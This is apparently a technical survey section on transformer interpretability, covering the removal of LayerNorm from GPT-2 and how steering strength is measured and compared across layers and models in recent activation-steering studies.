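Removing normalisation is another way to find out what it contributes. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained all four sizes of GPT-2 while replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, letting the model adapt after each replacement. The final GPT-2 XL had a validation loss of 2.51, compared with 2.48 for a control that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm.

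In GPT-2 Small, they compared direct logit attribution with the effect of subtracting each attention head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the control. Without LayerNorm, the error was exactly 0, because removing a component no longer changes the divisor. Attribution in an ordinary model can therefore be far off even with the correct final scale, at least for individual heads.

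Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation in one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. The errors in these estimates were about the same with and without LayerNorm, so they probably come from other non-linear parts of the model.

Removing LayerNorm also made the first token's norm much less unusual. In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, it jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer. To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues had penalized differences in scale between positions, which would encourage this result, but they saw the same change in runs without the penalty. One explanation is that, with a fixed divisor, a vector seven times longer gives the next sublayer an input seven times larger.

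Attention sinks were more persistent. The share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can have sinks without an extremely long vector at position 0.

The retrained models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, retraining lowered the average entropy of the predictions from 2.86 to 2.53. The original model has a few neurons in its last MLP that write long vectors and affect all the logits about equally. They regulate confidence mainly through the final normalisation, where a longer residual stream vector gives a larger divisor and so a flatter prediction. Setting the three strongest of these neurons to their average values raised the original model's loss but did not affect the loss of the model without LayerNorm. Direct logit attribution would largely miss their role in the original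 model, because it holds the divisor fixed.

A fixed divisor would stop the "Paris" component from shrinking in the logit lens, but the growing norm would again affect the curve. If every layer were divided by the final RMS of 6.25, the component would stay at 0.8, but the length of the whole decoded vector would rise from 8 when the stream's norm is 50 to 40 when it is 250. Early predictions would then tend to look less certain because the stream's norm was smaller.

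## Case: comparing steering strength across layers and models

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, whereas probes and lenses only read activations. The vector is meant to change the model's output, for example by making it more truthful or turning it towards a topic such as Paris. Researchers often compare how well steering works at different layers or in models of different sizes. The comparison is fair only if the added vector is equally strong in each case, and "equally strong" can be defined in several ways when activation norms differ.

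### One coefficient, many angles

To build a steering vector, researchers usually run two contrasting sets of texts through the model and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. With d for this difference, additive steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αd

where α is the steering coefficient. Many researchers first scale d to unit length, so that α is the length of the added vector. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing α as ad hoc tuning.

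If the added vector is orthogonal to h, it turns h by an angle θ with

tan θ = ‖αd‖ / ‖h‖

Adding a steering vector of length 8 turns an activation of norm 20 by about 22 degrees, but one of norm 160 by only about 3 degrees. The next sublayer normalises its input, so it responds to the change in direction. The same coefficient is therefore a weaker intervention at layers with larger norms.

Differences between models can be even larger. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured mean activation norms of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 19 or 20. A vector of length 10 is 29% of the mean norm in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen. They therefore used coefficients up to 10 in Llama and up to 1,000 in Qwen.

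Raw length is still the right unit for comparing how much added vectors contribute directly to the logits. If the added vector doesn't change the outputs of later layers, it reaches the end of the stack at its original length, wherever it was added. The final normalisation then divides it by about the same number, so a vector of length 8 makes about the same direct contribution from layer 5 as from layer 30. Its effect on the layers in between depends instead on its relative strength, which is its length divided by the norm of the activation.

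### Five units of strength

The table lists the units in current use, with v for the steering vector scaled to unit length and c for the chosen strength.

| Unit | Vector added to token t | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw length | c · v | The length added to the stream |
| Fraction of each token's norm | c · ‖hₜ‖ · v | The turn, for tokens that start at the same angle to v |
| Fraction of the layer's mean norm | c · (mean of ‖h‖) · v | The turn of a token with average norm |
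| Multiple of the class difference | c · d | The size relative to the contrast in the data |
| Angle | As much of v as the token needs | The final cosine with v |

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, set steering strength as a fraction of each token's activation norm. This adjusts for differences between layers and models, but it also applies to position 0, where the norm in Llama-3.1-8B is 310 times the usual. At a strength of 0.5, adding an orthogonal vector turns every token's activation by 27 degrees, including the first. A fixed vector half as long as a typical activation would turn that first one by less than a tenth of a degree. Models rely on the nearly constant vector at position 0, so turning it could damage the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. Steering only the generated tokens avoids this problem.

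Setting the steering strength as a fraction of the layer's mean norm adds the same vector at every position, but the first token can distort the mean. In a prompt of 100 tokens where the first has 310 times the norm of the others, the mean is 4.1 times the typical norm. A strength of 0.2 times the mean is then 0.82 times the norm of an ordinary token, which turns ordinary tokens by 39 degrees instead of 11. With 1,000 tokens, the mean is only 1.3 times the typical norm, so the real strength also depends on the length of the texts used to calculate the mean. In a comparison across layers, the real strength would jump at the layer where the first token's norm surges.

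Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's data show such a discrepancy. Their mean norm of 1,577 for Qwen3-1.7B covers all prompt tokens, including the fixed ones from the chat template, while the generated tokens averaged about 840. A coefficient of 1,000 is 63% of the prompt mean and 119% of the generated-token mean. Adding an orthogonal vector at 119% would multiply the norm by 1.56 and leave a cosine of 0.64 with the original activation. They measured 1.57 and 0.64, so the generated-token mean describes the intervention much better.

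*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that activation norms varied much more across all prompt tokens than across generated tokens. At three-quarters of the depth of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the norm was 11% of its mean for generated tokens and 479% for all prompt tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 12.5% and 140%. A median, or a mean over the tokens that the intervention will change, would be a safer reference than a mean over all prompt tokens.

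### Class differences and natural size

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) argues for measuring steering strength relative to the class difference rather than as a fraction of the activation norm. The study steers a vision-language model that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. Zhou calculated a "fear" direction from unrelated scenes, and adding half of the class difference raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27% to 76%.

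At the steered layers, 22 to 24, activations had mean norms of about 244 to 391, while the class differences had norms of only 33 to 59. Zhou concludes that scaling by the activation norm would make the intervention about seven times larger than any contrast in the data and produce degenerate text.

This objection applies only to a strength of one full norm. Adding 0.14 of the norm would give about the same push as adding one class difference. If the shortest class difference belongs to the layer with the smallest norm and the longest to the layer with the largest, the ratio of class difference to norm varies only from 0.135 to 0.151 over the three layers. In that case, a researcher could use either unit and get almost the same results. Adding a full class difference isn't necessarily safe either. It lowered balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.34 on the emotion-recognition task that Zhou used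 to choose the strength.

Class differences have a clear meaning as a unit, since one unit is the gap the model produces between two kinds of input. But steering at that natural size may do very little. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested task-specific steering vectors in a Llama and a Qwen model. At the strengths chosen for steering, the vectors had normalised effects of 0.82 in Llama and 0.54 in Qwen. Vectors shrunk to the size of the models' natural activation changes had effects below 0.02 in both models.

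The larger vectors also raise doubts about whether the effect is specific to the intended task. In Qwen, a vector for a different task had an effect of 0.67 at the same length, more than the vector for the intended task, while a random vector had an effect of 0.18. If the lengths had not been matched, the intended vector could have seemed special just because it was longer.

### Does steerability increase with model size?

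In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) report the broadest test of how units affect a comparison between models. They steered 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. For each concept, they subtracted the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it completed neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is".

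With a common set of default choices, steerability appeared to increase with model size. Wu and colleagues added the unscaled difference with one fixed coefficient at a fixed relative depth and measured the probability of the concept's first token. The effect rose steadily over the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They stress that this trend is not an established claim in the steering literature, citing Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that steering became less effective in larger models.

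The fixed coefficient changed activations by different relative amounts across models, because the length of the unscaled difference varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation norm, with no consistent relation to model size. If the vectors were orthogonal to the activations, a coefficient of 1 would turn the activations by 7 degrees in one model and 15 in another. Zhou prefers this "raw" unit, which expresses strength as a multiple of the class difference. It may suit a single model, but it does not give equal relative strength across models.

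Scaling every vector to a fixed fraction of the norm made the strengths comparable, but the results still depended on the layer and the fraction. A concept passed if its vector favoured its own words over those of a matched concept, the matched concept's vector did the opposite, and random vectors did neither. At two-thirds of the depth and a strength of one full norm, the share of concepts that passed was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. A reader could conclude from these shares that steerability declines with model size.

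The researchers therefore chose the layer and strength using some of the 24 concepts and tested that choice on the rest. The pass rates became 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The main measure was the change in log-probability of the target words relative to the control words. Its slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so the trend was not significant.

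Over the 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the top of that interval would add 3.3 to an average effect of about 12, so a moderate increase remains possible. The interval may also be too narrow, because it comes from resampling concepts, not models. The average effects in the five models were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on these averages gives nearly the same slope, but its interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3. The effect varies too much from one model size to the next for five models to show how steerability changes with size.

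### Units alone do not explain the trend

Wu and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the same five models to find out which default choice had produced the apparent increase. They kept the 24 concepts and the log-probability measure fixed, and tested the four combinations of raw or norm-scaled strength with a fixed or held-out choice of layer and strength. None showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 with raw strength and the fixed choice (interval −0.02 to +0.62), and +0.31 with norm-scaled strength and the held-out choice (−2.87 to +4.05).

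The trend therefore disappeared once the researchers replaced the first-token probability with the log-probability contrast, even with raw units and a fixed layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three default choices removes the increase. The factor analysis supports this for the measure of success, but it doesn't test the other two corrections with the original first-token measure. The relative strength also varied with no consistent relation to size, so it is unlikely to cause a steady increase by itself.

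The researchers qualify their null result because the Qwen3 models are separate training runs that may differ in more than size, and because ruling out a trend of +0.3 per doubling would take roughly three to four times as many concepts or models. Steering had a significant positive effect in all five models of 24 billion parameters or more, but the researchers tested these models with a coarser choice of layers and strengths and don't use them to estimate a trend. They also warn that equal fractions of the norm may not have equal functional effects.

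Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, for example, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features, and pushed Qwen3-1.7B away from three features at once. This filled 7 of 72 outputs with placeholder text. Random vectors that changed the norm and direction of the residual stream by nearly the same amount did so in 6 of 2,400 outputs.

### Fixed angle, varying norm

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the norm of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two by setting the final cosine γ with the steering direction and multiplying the norm by a chosen factor β:

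h′ = β‖h‖ · (γv + √(1 − γ²) · w)

Here w is the unit vector along the part of h orthogonal to v. They steered seven models at three-quarters of their depth, with β between 0.9 and 1.2, towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic language.

The table shows how much the steering multiplied perplexity on ordinary text, with the norm preserved and with it increased by 20%. It also gives the relative strength that plain addition would need to reach the same cosine if the activation started orthogonal to v.

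| Final cosine | Turn | Relative strength needed | Perplexity ratio, norm preserved | Perplexity ratio, norm up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At a fixed angle, changing the norm had little effect on how well the steering worked. The average gain on the steering tasks varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the values of β. The norm had a much larger effect on perplexity at large angles, and Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the concept while norm controls stability.

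The stability result has limited practical use because the norm matters most where steering has already ruined the text. At a cosine of 0.7, even the best setting multiplied perplexity by 84, and the gain on the steering tasks was smaller than at 0.3. A cosine of 0.3 kept most of the available gain, and perplexity there was almost the same with either norm.

They suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for information besides the concept. That is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which gives the next sublayer the same input whether the norm is r or 1.2r. But increasing the norm by 20% makes every later write 17% shorter relative to the stream. Those writes are responses to an abnormal input, so the model may predict better when they have less effect.

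Position 0 may also explain another of their comparisons, in which they calibrated two norm-preserving methods to the same average cosine. One method added a fixed vector and then restored each token's original norm, and the other rotated every token by a fixed angle. At large angles, rotation led to much higher perplexity. The first token's activation has an extremely large norm, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as far as the rest. Repeating the comparison without steering position 0 would test this explanation.

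### Best-layer curves under different units

Many steering papers try several layers and report the best one. If every layer gets the same raw coefficient, the differences between layers partly reflect activation norm. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared layers this way in Gemma 2 2B and found that later layers generally worked better, while large coefficients harmed performance in early layers. Norm growth across layers predicts this pattern, because a coefficient that is moderate for a late layer can overwhelm the activations of an early one. The paper also links the pattern to norm growth and uses this to motivate adaptive coefficients.

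Choosing the strength separately at each layer removes most of this problem, provided the range of strengths is wide enough. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) did this in three models and still found clear differences between layers. The differences closely followed d′, which measures the separation between the two classes in standard deviations. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Because d′ doesn't change when all of a layer's activations are scaled up together, this result is good evidence that some layers really are better places to steer.

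Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, comes closest to a comparison in two units. The study steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It reports both the coefficient α and the relative strength η:

η = |α| · m / r

Here m is the average length of the seven steering vectors at a layer, and r is the layer's mean activation norm. Raj selected the layers by α, which is measured in multiples of the average class difference. The best layers were at 35–52% of the depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and at 63–70% in Qwen2.5.

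A separate experiment held η at 0.20 at seven depths and measured how steering one behaviour affected the other six. The average effect was 0.036 at 42% of the depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. The most frequently selected depth in the first sweep was also 42%, so unequal strength probably doesn't explain the peak in the middle. This evidence is indirect because the second experiment measured side effects, not the intended effect. It also averaged over four models, so it can't confirm the later peak in Qwen2.5.

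Relative strength (η) also predicted damage well. Across 56 interventions, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text.

Wu and colleagues found a different curve at equal relative strength. In four models, the effect rose with depth and peaked in late layers. For every Qwen3 model in their main analysis, the held-out procedure selected a depth of about 80%. This was the deepest option, so the best layer could have been even later.

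The two studies measured different effects, which could explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues measured the log-probability of words such as "Eiffel", which a vector added near the output can raise directly. Raj measured which of two answers the model preferred, so the vector had to influence a decision about the question. Wu and colleagues also steered more strongly, running their layer comparison at one full norm, five times Raj's 0.20. In their example from Llama-3.1-8B, a strength of 0.2 produced a fluent story set in Paris, while 0.35 produced little except the word "Parisian". Their layer comparison may therefore reflect a strength at which the model can no longer write normally.

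### Layers left after the intervention

At equal relative strength, a steering vector added at an early layer still passes through more layers than one added late. Those layers can amplify it, convert it into other information or cancel it. If they do none of these, the growth of the residual stream dilutes it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the norm grows 8.8 times between layers 4 and 28, so a vector added at layer 4 with a relative strength of 0.20 has, if unchanged, a relative strength of only 0.023 at layer 28, compared with 0.20 for a vector added there. Equal relative strength therefore favours late layers for direct effects on the output.

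Using steering vectors of equal raw length at every layer removes that advantage but rotates early activations much further, so no single unit makes both effects equal across layers. Testing the same layers once at equal raw length and once at equal relative strength would show how much the resulting curve depends on the unit. None of these studies reports both versions. Raj gives both units for the selected interventions but ran the full layer sweep only in multiples of the class difference.

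*From Behavior to Mechanism* chose layer 40 from the layers with similar probe accuracy so that half the network could still respond to the added vector. The same layer number leaves less computation after it in a shallower model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives the relative depth of layer 24 as 86% in Qwen2.5-7B but only 71% in Ministral-3-8B. That leaves about 4 layers in Qwen and 10 in Ministral.

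The same paper found that steering directions rotate with depth. One direction kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 with itself across 14 to 16 layers, but the others became nearly orthogonal to themselves. A researcher who calculates a new vector at each layer therefore changes both the layer and the vector, so a peak at one layer may mean that the best vector came from that layer, not that the layer responds most strongly.

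Having too few layers left may explain a steering failure that *Look Before You Steer* (2026) attributes to activation norm. In Gemma 2 2B, steering collapsed at layer 24, which is 92% of the way through the model. The norm was about 188 there and 75 at layer 22, and the paper concludes that its fixed range of coefficients applied 2.5 times as much force at layer 24. But those coefficients multiply the layer's norm, so the relative strength was the same at both layers. The longer steering vector could still have a larger direct effect on the logits, but the model also had almost no layers left to process it.

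Random vectors can help to separate a layer's general sensitivity from the effect of a particular steering direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this sensitivity by adding ten random vectors ε of unit length, each scaled to 1% of the activation's norm:

λ(l) = average of ‖f(h + αε) − f(h)‖ / α, with α = 0.01 · ‖h‖

The function f gives the logits that the remaining layers produce from h. The vectors have equal relative strength at every layer, but dividing by α gives the change in logits per unit of raw length. If a 1% push changes the logits equally at two layers, and one layer has eight times the norm of the other, the layer with the larger norm has a λ one-eighth as large. The paper treats a high λ as a sign of instability, so late layers could look more stable just because their norms are larger. Multiplying λ by the layer's norm would correct for this.

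Raj tested the selected interventions against random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors. The steering vectors changed the preference for the intended answers by 0.124 on average, and the random vectors changed it by about 0.001. This rules out the length of the added vector as the explanation at the layers used for those interventions. The control does not cover the rest of the layer sweep, where a layer's general sensitivity to added vectors could still affect the shape of the curve.
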